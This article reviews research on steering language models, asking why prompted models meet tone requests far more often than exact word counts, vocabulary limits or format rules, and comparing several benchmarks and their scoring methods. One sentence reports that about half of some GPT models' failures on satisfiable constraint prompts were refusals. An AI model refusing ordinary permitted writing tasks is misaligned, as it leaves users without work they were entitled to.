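# Why language models are easier to steer in style than in word count or vocabulary

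## Style requests, hard constraints and three ways to change a model's output

Large language models are programs that write text in response to instructions. A branch of research called controllable text generation studies how to make that text fit stated conditions, such as a tone, a length or a vocabulary. Models do not meet all such conditions equally well. Take a user who wants a short piece about ocean tides and adds one of these five instructions:

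1. Write formally.
2. Write under 100 words.
3. Write exactly 100 words.
4. Never use "however".
5. Use only the 1,000 commonest English words.

A careful human writer could follow any of them, but would probably find the third fiddly and the fifth tedious. For a language model, the differences between these requests are more fundamental, and they don't match the everyday distinction between style and form. Explaining why requires describing how a model produces text and where someone can intervene.

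### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it takes in all the text so far, the user's instruction included, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software then picks a token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the process as a product, with C for the condition and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens:

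P(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, C)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the condition and on all the tokens before it.

An instruction can only affect the output by changing these next-token probabilities. "Write formally" can change them almost everywhere, for example by making "therefore" a little more likely than "so". "Write exactly 100 words" has little effect on the fortieth word, but it requires the text to end right after the hundredth. The model also can't change a token once it has written it, so it can't trim an earlier sentence if it reaches word 97 with too much left to say. Many current models can draft and count in written working before they answer, but they produce that working one token at a time too.

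The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results are called activations. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, from the previous layer's results and the activations of earlier tokens. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviour and the activations to the path a model takes through it on one occasion.

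### Prompts, steering vectors and changed weights

A prompt changes only the input. When the user types "write formally" before the task, the model computes activations for those words and uses them to generate later tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes this as control that enters through the initial context and still guides the text much further on. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes a prompt as affecting some tokens strongly and others barely at all. This uneven influence seems well suited to an instruction like "never use 'however'", which matters only where the model might otherwise have used the word.

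A steering vector changes the model's activations directly. The researcher picks a property, such as formality, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, and averages the model's activations over each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector, and software adds a multiple of it to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes. The researcher can adjust the strength, layer and token positions, or switch it off, without changing the weights. In the simplest version, the addition stays the same however many words the model has written.

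Changing the weights means further training, usually called fine-tuning. An algorithm uses examples of the desired output, or rewards for it, to adjust the weights so that such output becomes more probable. Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so a common alternative is the LoRA adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them, formed by multiplying two much smaller matrices. The change applies to every prompt while the adapter is attached, whereas a prompt instruction has to be included each time.

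*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares the three methods on 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each, but does not use the same model for all of them. It tests steering and fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and uses OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 as a baseline for prompting. A gap between GPT-4 with a prompt and Llama with a steering vector could therefore come from the difference in models rather than the difference in methods.

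### Sorting the requests

Researchers commonly divide requests into "hard" and "soft", but they disagree about which requests belong in each group. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) counts a constraint as hard if a script can test it, such as "exactly 100 words", and soft if checking it takes subjective interpretation. Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) make the same distinction in *ULTRABENCH*. Liang and colleagues instead classify requests by what they control, counting structure and vocabulary as hard and sentiment, style and topic as soft.

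The two approaches agree on most of the five instructions, but other schemes differ. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) treats length and keywords as hard constraints, and structure and style as soft ones. *SEIF* (2026) lists 25 types of "soft" constraint, including word counts, sentence counts, standard formats such as JSON, and imitation of Shakespeare. Success rates on "soft constraints" in two papers can therefore measure quite different things. Even the "linguistic style" group in *ULTRABENCH* consists of rules about capitals, punctuation, quotation marks and highlighting. With about 75 constraints in each prompt, GPT-4.1 met 92% of the constraints in that group and 67% of those on length and layout, but this difference doesn't show how well it follows instructions about tone.

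It is more useful to sort requests by three questions. Can a text meet the request to a degree? Can one sentence show whether the text meets it? Does the model have to keep a running count as it writes, such as the number of words so far?

| Request | Met to a degree? | Visible in one sentence? | Running count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write formally | Yes | Largely | No |
| Write under 100 words | No | No | A rough one |
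| Write exactly 100 words | No | No | An exact one |
| Never use "however" | No | A breach is | No |
| Use only the 1,000 commonest words | No | A breach is | No |

A style request concerns the general manner of a text, such as its tone or formality. A text can satisfy a style request to varying degrees, but it either meets a hard constraint or breaks it. By this definition, four of the five instructions are hard constraints. They include the ban on "however", which is easy to follow, so calling a constraint hard does not mean that it is difficult.

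Whether compliance is a matter of degree also depends partly on how it is scored. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) marks every constraint as pass or fail and also scores partial compliance. A 48-word response to a request for 50 words scores about 0.96 but still fails. That near miss doesn't help a user who asked for exactly 50 words, perhaps to fit a form, whereas someone who asked for a formal letter can usually accept one informal sentence.

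How much a model has to keep track of as it writes depends on whether a single sentence can show that a request is being followed. A reader shown one sentence from the middle of a text can guess fairly well whether the writer was aiming for formality and can see whether the sentence contains "however", but can't tell whether the text will come to 100 words. For the two vocabulary rules, one sentence shows only whether that sentence complies, and the whole text complies only if every sentence does.

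A model needs a running count to write exactly 100 words, but it can stay under 100 with only a rough estimate of its length, for example by stopping at 60. Early evidence fits the idea that models often miss exact counts, and miss them more often as the counts grow. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for set numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs. It failed 46% of the time when the number was five, 78% when it was ten and every time when it was twenty. The answers were often close, and the researchers called the model "accurate but not precise" on structure. GPT-3 is too old for its failure rates to tell us much about current models, but it is worth testing whether they also come close and miss more often as the number grows.

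Vasileva's newer results suggest that keeping a small running count, such as a number of sentences, need not be hard when it is the only constraint. Her benchmark covers 15 models and 36 kinds of constraint, all checked by verifiers, programs that apply fixed rules. When a prompt contained just one constraint, the models on average produced the right number of sentences 100% of the time and avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time. Across prompts with one to twelve constraints, they avoided the forbidden word 90% of the time but produced the right number of sentences only 54% of the time. Vasileva concludes that adding constraints most affects those that need tracking throughout the text and hardly affects one-off decisions.

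In one of her tests, models asked only to avoid a particular letter of the alphabet succeeded just 47% of the time, even though the task requires no counting. Most violations came in the first fifth of the response, which suggests that the problem was avoiding ordinary words more than remembering the instruction. Banning a fairly common letter rules out a good part of the dictionary, as the list of 1,000 permitted words does, while banning "however" rules out one word that has easy substitutes.

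### Why "style versus format" is a poor dividing line

Models follow some format requests reliably. When a bullet list was the only constraint, the 15 models Vasileva tested produced one 99% of the time. Bullet points are purely a matter of format, so it would be too simple to say that models are good at style and bad at format.

With steering vectors, too, both the easiest and the hardest traits to steer include style and format. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing traits and tested them on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model graded how strongly each trait came through. Bullet points, step-by-step layout, and formal and informal tone were among the ten best-steered traits on both models. Rhyme, the style of a tweet, and a question-and-answer layout were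 among the ten worst on both.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors work best for traits that models already tend towards and that affect a text as a whole. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mostly at the ends of lines. This is plausible, but the ranking only partly supports it. The vectors worked well for capitals for emphasis and rhetorical questions, which appear at scattered points in a text, and badly for a question-and-answer layout, which shapes the entire text. How familiar a trait is to the model may matter more than how evenly it is spread across the text, but a ranking of 36 traits on two small models is too little evidence to separate the two effects.

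Rhyme also shows how much the result depends on the exact wording of a request. Models handle a loose request for a rhyming poem well, and *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) assumes that they can write rhymed verse. The same study found them poor at recognising rhyme in existing poems: they missed pairs that sound alike but look different, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words that merely share letters at the end. Strict requests reveal this trouble with sound. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked three models for short Modern Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme, for instance one that had to begin on the third-last syllable and match the consonant before the stressed vowel. Over 26 such requests, Claude 3.7 produced valid poems 3.8% of the time, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o never did. When a program checked each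 draft and returned the errors, for up to 15 attempts, Claude 3.7 reached 73.1%.

The result is weak evidence about rhyme in general, because the test was small, used older models and covered only one language, and some drafts failed for rhyming more fully than the request allowed. It does show that a style request can become a hard constraint if it is worded exactly enough, as a length request does when "under 100 words" becomes "exactly 100". To rhyme, the model must remember a sound from an earlier line and match it in the right place, though it doesn't need to keep a running count. Counting words may be one case of a wider difficulty with anything the model must remember and act on later.

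### A claim that evidence could refute

The descriptive part of the claim is that a given model will meet a request for formality more often than a request for exactly 100 words or a vocabulary limited to 1,000 words, if the method of control is the same and the grading is about equally strict. This would be false if models hit exact lengths as often as they wrote formally, or if the gap closed when every sentence had to be formal. It would be true only of prompting if a steering vector or an adapter could control a text's length as readily as its tone.

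The proposed explanation is that some constraints are harder because the model has to keep a running count. If so, "under 100 words" and "never use 'however'" should be nearly as easy to follow as "write formally", and only "exactly 100 words" should be clearly harder. The list of 1,000 words is the best test of this, because a program could check each word without reference to any other. If models fail at it anyway, as the 47% success rate on avoiding a single letter suggests they might, something other than the running count must explain their trouble with vocabulary.

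## How well prompted models follow each kind of instruction

Most people control language models by prompting them. Researchers usually measure how well this works with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule for each instruction. The most direct evidence on style comes from benchmarks that put a request for tone and a hard constraint in the same prompt, because both are then tested on the same model and topic, with the same other instructions competing.

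### Tone and hard constraints in the same prompt

Yun and colleagues built ULTRABENCH by turning ordinary web pages into lists of instructions. GPT-4.1 described up to five soft features of each page: its theme, assumed situation, style, tone and use of examples. Programs listed hard constraints, which a rule can check, such as keywords or the number of sentences, and edited the page so that more of these constraints applied to it. The edited page satisfied the whole list, so the instructions could all be met at once. The model under test had to write a new text that met them, on average about 75 hard constraints and five soft requests.

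Verifiers scored the hard constraints, and a language model judged whether the text met each soft request. GPT-4.1 met 96% of the soft requests and 80% of the hard constraints. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed similar gaps of 14 to 15 points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was an exception, meeting 68% of the soft requests and 70% of the hard constraints. None of the seven models met every hard constraint in any prompt.

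This gap only roughly measures the difference between style and length. The soft score gives "write about gluten-free travel in Italy" the same weight as "keep a casual tone", and staying on topic is presumably easier. The length score also pools word counts with paragraph counts, named sections and postscripts, and its word-count instructions only set limits, such as "at least" or "less than" some number, rather than exact totals.

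All seven models did worse on length and layout, and on how often a word or letter should appear, than on required content and on surface rules such as capitals and commas. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67% on length and layout, 69% on word and letter frequencies, and 89% on required content. These scores fit the idea that running counts cause the trouble, but the arrangement of the instructions also mattered. When Yun and colleagues sorted the instructions by kind, GPT-4.1's score on word and letter frequencies rose to 82%, while its score on length and layout rose only to 70%. Handling a long, jumbled list seems to explain much of the difficulty with frequencies but much less of the difficulty with length.

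GPT-4.1 usually erred by trying to follow an instruction and failing, such as by writing too few words, and less often by ignoring the instruction. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's own texts, Llama 3.2 3B, another small open model, rose from 71% to 76% on the hard constraints but fell from 83% to 58% on the soft requests.

For a score on tone alone, the better source is Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. They asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and office memos, with between one and 20 extra instructions drawn from a set of 21. The tone instruction named one of four tones, for instance "formal and authoritative" or "empathetic and apologetic". Their results for individual instructions vary enormously:

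| Instruction | Lowest pass rate among the seven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Use a given tone | 99% | 100% |
| No sentence over 25 words | 100% | 100% |
| Include given keywords | 88% | 99% |
| Avoid given keywords | 75% | 100% |
| Paragraphs of two to four sentences | 62% | 91% |
| Two or three paragraphs in all | 57% | 99% |
| Reading-ease score of 70 to 80 | 42% | 81% |
| Body text in dash lists only | 7% | 99% |

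Every model kept to the requested tone almost every time, even though the average prompt carried about ten instructions. The low pass mark helped, since a model judge scored tone from 0 to 10 and a 5, which the scale labels "neutral", was enough to pass. But that can't be the whole reason tone came out ahead, because the programs that checked the other rules were lenient too. A text passed the dash-list rule if half its lines began with a dash, and DeepSeek-R1 8B still passed only 7% of the time.

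Purpura and colleagues asked models for text with a Flesch reading-ease score between 70 and 80, and no model managed it much more than 80% of the time. The score is calculated from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word. "Write simply" would have been an ordinary style request, but the exact wording made it a hard constraint, as it did with the Greek rhymes. The target also competed with other instructions. In five of the seven models, texts that used the required keywords were less likely to fall within the readability range.

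The ban on keywords was harder to follow than a ban on "however", because the forbidden words could include "camera" or "battery life" in a text selling a smartphone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still avoided them more than 99% of the time, but Mixtral, an older open model, did so only 75% of the time.

Older results show that style was not always this easy to control. Lu and colleagues, whose GPT-3 tests produced the failures on exact counts described earlier, also paid people to rate the style of its writing from −2 to 2. Passages meant to sound optimistic averaged 1.6 and sad ones 1.2, but humorous ones averaged −0.1. When asked to make the reader angry, GPT-3 tended to write about anger. Its success also depended on the subject. Plain, functional prose scored about 1.5 when the subject was strawberries but 0.3 or 0.4 when it was sunsets. The raters agreed with one another only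 modestly, and their average ratings can't be compared with failure rates on word counts. Still, the study suggests that GPT-3 could produce some styles well but not others.

### From one hard constraint to twelve

Vasileva considered including the instruction "maintain formal tone throughout" in her benchmark but rejected it because no fixed rule can check it. Her benchmark therefore doesn't test tone or style. It only compares hard constraints with one another, though it does so unusually thoroughly.

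Vasileva gave each of the 15 models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.5, more than 4,500 prompts. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on a topic such as renewable energy and adds between one and twelve of the 36 kinds of constraint. One of her examples asks for exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight characters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Verifiers made 369,753 checks in all. Except in a separate set of deliberately impossible prompts, a program screened out combinations that no text could satisfy, such as exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. Vasileva also kept the targets in the same range throughout, so each constraint is no stricter in a prompt with twelve constraints than in a prompt with one.

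The table shows the average pass rate for some of the 36 constraints, where the pass rate is the share of responses that fully met the constraint. The last column shows how much the partial-credit score exceeded the pass rate.

| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all prompts | Partial credit minus pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 10 |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 16 |
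| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| Bullet list with a set number of items | 99% | 67% | 3 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 20 |
| Never repeat a two-word sequence | 51% | 52% | 40 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% | 49 |
| Keep every word within a length range | 82% | 47% | 50 |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Never use a word twice | 47% | 28% | 50 |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% | 34 |

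Instructions to write an exact word count, with targets between 40 and 60, were among the hardest to follow. Their pass rate over all prompts was 15% or less.

Paragraph and sentence counts were easy on their own, but the targets were small. Vasileva's examples mention three paragraphs or six sentences, which require a much shorter running count than 50 words. In the last row of the table, the text had to include the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", and the model could choose N itself. Models still stated the right number only 22% of the time. They had trouble tracking how long their own text was or would be, as well as matching a length set by someone else.

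Difficulty with counting doesn't by itself explain the results in the rows for words and letters. Models told never to use a word twice failed more than half the time, even when that was the only constraint. This rule requires no counting, but the model has to check each new word against everything it has already written and avoid repeating common words like "the" and "of".

Adding constraints lowered the pass rates in a regular way. With k constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate for each one was close to

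72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each further constraint left about 92% of the previous rate. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The decline was not equally steep for everything. Structural constraints, the group with exact numbers of words, sentences, paragraphs, lines and characters, lost their initial pass rate twice as fast as lexical ones, the group with required and forbidden words and letters. The exact paragraph count, for instance, lost far more than the forbidden word did.

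A user usually needs a response to meet all the constraints at once, which happens much less often than meeting any one of them. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. This is mostly because the probabilities multiply. A model that independently met each of eight constraints 90% of the time would meet all of them in only 43% of its responses (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of constraints. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

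Models differed widely around these averages. If every model had met each constraint 41% of the time, independently, fewer than one response in a thousand would have met all eight. The actual share was far higher, presumably because strong models and easy combinations produced most of the successes. GPT-5.5 met 98% of individual constraints when a prompt had one, 80% when it had eight and 53% when it had twelve. It met every constraint in a prompt more than half the time with up to six constraints, whereas 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Planning, revising and retrying helped models meet at most one or two more constraints.

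Some of the low scores reflect how models formatted their answers. Vasileva asked models to mark their final answer with tags and scored only the tagged text. If the tags were missing, the verifiers checked the entire response. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the tags less than half the time, so its reasoning was often scored along with its answer. Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 moved it from tenth place to second. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy were refusals. The figures therefore probably understate how well these models can follow each constraint. The ranking of the constraints is more reliable than the absolute rates, but it also depends on the chosen targets. Models might well have done better if asked for exactly 12 words instead of 50.

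No text could satisfy every constraint in the impossible prompts, so the responses show which constraints the models kept most often. They avoided a forbidden word in 93% of cases and hit an exact word count in 3%.

### What near misses predict

The table's last column shows the gap, which is the average partial credit, scored from 0 to 1 by Vasileva's verifiers, minus the pass rate. Models asked never to repeat a word earned 79% of the available credit but passed only 28% of the time, a gap of 50 points. When models were asked to describe a scene in JSON, a structured data format, the gap was almost zero because the responses either matched the specification or missed it entirely.

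She reads a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it for the whole text. If so, compliance should fall most for constraints with large gaps when others compete with them, and on the whole it did. Across the 36 types, the rank correlation between the gap and the slope of the decline was −0.58, meaning that compliance tended to fall faster where the gap was larger. Compliance with exact paragraph counts, which had a gap of 20 points, fell steeply, while compliance with required words, which had a gap of 2, fell slowly.

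This is a useful rule of thumb, but it supports the running-count explanation less than the paper's discussion suggests. The discussion's leading example of a constraint that needs sustained attention is "counting words", which it labels W1. In both of the paper's tables, however, W1 is the rule that every word must be unique, and the exact word count is S1. The 50-point gap is therefore a result for the rule against repeating words, and isn't evidence about counting.

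The discussion lists the forbidden letter both among the constraints that degrade fastest and among the three that hold up best. The pass rates support the second description, since the models did no worse with it over all prompts than when it was the only constraint. The ban on repeated two-word sequences also combines a large gap with almost no decline. Both were already difficult on their own, and adding other constraints made them little harder.

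The size of the gap also depends on how generous each scoring rule is. An otherwise clean paragraph with one forbidden letter loses very little partial credit, whereas a JSON response with one broken bracket can lose all of its credit. A constraint's initial difficulty predicted the decline almost as well as the gap did, with a correlation of 0.57. With only 36 constraints, the difference between the two predictors is too small to show that continuing to follow a constraint is a separate ability from meeting it initially.

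### When instructions get in each other's way

Vasileva removed impossible combinations to isolate the effect of the number of instructions. Real prompts aren't screened this way. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew instructions at random from a pool of 22, all checked by verifiers, and put up to 20 in one prompt without removing those that conflicted. The instructions included writing valid JSON, staying within 50 words, avoiding the word "however" and starting with "Answer:".

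When given one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each followed it about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude followed 60% of them, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Compliance fell least for lexical rules and most for rules on format and length. It stayed high throughout for the rules that banned "however", required all-lowercase text or banned question marks. It fell fastest for the rules that required exactly five bullet points, the opening "Answer:", a closing "Summary:" line or valid JSON.

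In two benchmarks with different instructions and largely different models, the models followed rules about particular words well even when the prompt held many instructions, but did poorly on rules about the shape and size of the whole text. The causes of the poor results were partly different. JSON was the main source of conflict in Anand and Chattaraj's pool of instructions. A response that consists only of valid JSON can't also begin with "Answer:" or carry section headings, and the researchers count nine such instructions that JSON rules out. Six other pairs of instructions also contradict each other, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Going by their list, even a perfect response to a prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions could satisfy only 16 to 18 of them. Claude's 60%, or about 12 out of 20, should be compared with that maximum.

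One small result helps explain why models did poorly on length. When the only instruction was to stay under 50 words, Claude did so every time, as the running-count explanation predicts for an upper limit on its own. When it also had to include a reasoning section, it met both instructions only 40% of the time. The extra section takes up words, so the limit becomes harder to keep for reasons that have little to do with counting.

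JSON isn't difficult in itself either. In tests by Purpura and colleagues, all seven models passed the JSON instruction at least 97% of the time. Their format put the entire response inside a single field, where the text could still follow most other rules, and their scoring gave partial credit for small syntax errors. Anand and Chattaraj's version allowed nothing outside the JSON and conflicted with almost half the instructions in the pool. A pass rate for "JSON" or "format" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the prompt.

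Vasileva found almost no interference between instructions that a text could satisfy together, but Anand and Chattaraj found that about 12% of the possible pairs failed together more often than their separate pass rates predicted. For example, Claude never produced exactly five bullet points along with a section listing assumptions, perhaps because the listed assumptions added to the number of bullets. Vasileva had already excluded many awkward pairs, which may explain much of the difference. Interference doesn't explain the whole decline. GPT-5-mini showed the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but declined the most, so the number of instructions seems to have mattered more for that model.

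The order of the instructions had a smaller and less consistent effect. Yun and colleagues found that three small open models did a few points better on later instructions than on earlier ones. Purpura and colleagues found the same tendency in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral but the opposite in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Vasileva shuffled the order in every prompt, and position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in her results.

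Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions as a grouped checklist that merged overlapping rules and noted which rule should take priority in a conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but didn't reliably change Claude's. Adding filler text or only reordering the instructions helped GPT-5-mini much less, so the clearer wording probably accounts for most of its gain. Even with the checklist, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the instructions when there were 20.

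## Whether measurement makes style look easier

Benchmarks that test both tone and length usually give models higher scores for tone. But researchers measure the two in different ways, so some of the gap could come from the scoring. The objection runs in four steps:

1. A model judge scores a style request on a scale, and a middling score is enough to pass.
2. A verifier scores a length request by counting, and a text that is one word out fails.
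3. Models miss both kinds of target by similar margins.
4. Style therefore has a higher pass rate only because its test is more forgiving.

The first two premises are each true of some benchmarks, but rarely of the same one. Purpura and colleagues marked tone leniently, but their verifiers were lenient too. Yun and colleagues set limits on length rather than exact totals, and Vasileva asked for exact totals but didn't test style. The objection is therefore strongest when someone compares a 99% pass rate for tone from one benchmark with a 15% pass rate for exact word counts from another.

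The third premise is hard to check because the two kinds of error have no common unit. A text can be 4% short of a requested word count, but a 4% shortfall in formality has no clear meaning.

### How forgiving model judges are

Purpura and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two people on 250 responses. Its agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.94. If these are simple agreement rates, the judge's verdict differed from a person's about one time in six. All seven models failed the tone instruction far less often than that, so the 99% pass rate for tone is less precise than it looks. However, the sample covered every instruction that the judge scored, so the agreement figures are not specific to tone.

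A judge that sees one response at a time can also miss a real difference. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) put 40 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, with and without a small restriction such as "no commas". When GPT-4o-mini scored each response separately, the restrictions lowered quality by 3.5% on average. When it saw the restricted and unrestricted responses side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For a ban on bullet points, the drop was 12.9% when the responses were judged side by side, but there was no drop when they were scored separately.

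The researchers' explanation is that the restricted answers were accurate and well written but left things out, and a judge with nothing to compare them with didn't notice. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the single score combines four qualities and the paired one covers only comprehensiveness. But ten human raters, who also saw the responses in pairs, put the loss of comprehensiveness at 27%, so the paired figure doesn't seem exaggerated. The experiment concerned lost content, not style, but a judge deciding whether a single memo sounds formal is in much the same position, because it can't compare the memo with a more formal version.

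*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. It tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds instructions over several turns. Programs checked the format rules, and three model judges scored open-ended instructions such as tone or audience. Swapping one judge for another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the ranking of the models. Judged scores are therefore a fair guide to which model follows style requests best, but a poorer guide to whether style is easier than length, because that comparison depends on the absolute scores.

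Using the same model judge for both requests wouldn't make the comparison fair either. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges repeatedly check the same simulated personnel documents. The judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but their reasons kept changing. On word limits, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the judges kept reporting different word counts. A judge can therefore give a consistent verdict on length even when its word count is wrong.

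### One text, two rankings

A small invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. A user asks for 50 words about tides, in plain language for ten-year-olds, and a model answers:

The moon's pull makes the sea bulge on the side of Earth nearest the moon, and a second bulge forms on the far side. As the planet turns, most coasts pass through both bulges each day, so they have two high tides.

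The answer has 48 words. A judge would probably give it, say, 8 out of 10 for plain language, so it passes on style but fails on length.

Now suppose that the user allows a 10% tolerance on length, so that anything from 45 to 55 words passes, but wants a Flesch–Kincaid grade between 5 and 6. This formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

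The answer has 48 words, three sentences and 56 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 1.17 − 15.59, or about 4.4. That is slightly too easy, so the answer now fails the style test though it passes the length test.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for reading passages of 300 or 600 words at five levels of difficulty. Each level was a band on the average of four reading-grade formulas, such as grades 6 to 8 for the easiest. The passages differed from the requested length by 7% to 12% on average, but only 21% to 32% of them fell inside the difficulty band. At the two hardest levels, they scored roughly 9 to 12 grades above the middle of the band.

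However, the software in the first test corrected for errors in length but not in difficulty. Passages in pilot runs had been too short, so it requested up to 40% more words than the target at the easier levels. It also requested a new passage whenever one was more than 10% too short or 20% too long. In a separate test, the software measured the difficulty of existing passages and had models edit them until they fell inside the target band. This succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, usually within two rounds. The low difficulty scores in the first test therefore partly reflect the lack of a second try. That test was also small, with 38 passages per model.

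### When style gets a number

Other researchers have also found that models move a text's reading level in the right direction but miss the target. In *RepQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer patients' questions at grade 6. The answers' average grade level ranged from 2.8 to 9.4, depending on the model and the type of question. The researchers also asked four models to write at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models wrote harder text when asked for a higher grade, but on average they fell short of every target, and by more at the higher grades. Like GPT-3's near misses on length, this lends the third premise some support.

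This support is limited, however, because a reading grade is itself calculated from counts. To land in a narrow band, a model has to keep its averages on target across the whole text. Failures on reading grade may therefore show that numerical targets are hard to hit, whatever they measure, and provide little evidence about how well models control style in general.

*LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features* (Olar, 2025) compared a wider range of numerical targets. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, reworded a passage from the eighteenth-century novel *Tristram Shandy* to match the average CNN article on ten features. These included word count, the variety of verbs and adjectives, reading grade, and the age at which people typically learn the words. Each model made ten attempts with the targets and ten without, and Olar checked whether the targets brought the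 text closer to the average article. Two other versions of the experiment added sample articles to the prompt, and one also started from a CNN article instead of the novel.

The detailed results only partly support Olar's conclusion that models comply better with concrete features such as word count than with abstract ones such as lexical variation. Across the three versions and five models, giving the targets brought word count closer in all 15 comparisons, but it also brought the variety of verbs and the variety of adjectives closer in 14 each. It helped less with reading grade, which moved closer in 11, and with the age at which people learn the words, which moved closer in only 5. When the targets came from Yelp reviews instead, the instructions mostly made the match worse. Olar measured movement towards a target, not how often a model reached it, so the experiment doesn't show whether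 models control length more accurately than style.

*A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries* (Arvan, 2026) describes a system that answered patients' questions from their medical records in under 75 words. The prompt also asked for plain language. On the first try, 64% of the test answers met the rules on length and format, and word count accounted for 95% of the errors. After up to five tries, every answer met the rules. The answers then averaged 72.7 words, compared with 73.5 for clinicians' answers, but they were written at a grade 13.9 reading level, compared with 10.7 for the clinicians'.

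Length looks easier than style in the final answers, but it was a problem in the first attempts too. Arvan points out that the software retried only when an answer broke a rule on length or format, and that it did not check reading level. A later version rewrote each answer in a clinician's manner before a separate step shortened it. This brought the writing closer to the clinicians' but took 9.5 times as long.

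Other instructions in the prompt may also have made the answers harder to read. Arvan's system had to base every claim on a particular sentence in the record. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a similar effect in health summaries. Adding constraints raised the reading grade in all three models tested, and rules that tied the text to its source seemed to be the main cause.

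### Imitating an ordinary writer

A style test can be strict without a numerical target, for example by asking a model to write like a particular person. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Catch Me If You Can?* with 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Six models each received five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer. They had to write that text in the writer's style, without a description of the style.

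The researchers scored the results in four ways. They used one classifier to predict whether the imitation and the original had the same author, and another to list the five most likely authors. They also used statistical profiles of each author's vocabulary and grammar to find whose style was closest to the imitation. Finally, they used the AI detector GPTZero to predict whether a person had written the text. The table gives averages for three of the models on a subset of the texts.

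| Type of text | Same author as original | True author in top five | Nearest to author's style profile | Taken for human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| Email | 95% | 69% | 72% | 37% |
| Reddit | 68% | 35% | 72% | 11% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% | 83% | 9% |

On blogs, the same imitations scored 19% on one measure of authorship and 83% on another, the style profiles, where the bloggers' own posts scored about the same. Three of the four measures support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with informal personal style, but using only the style profiles would have led to the opposite conclusion.

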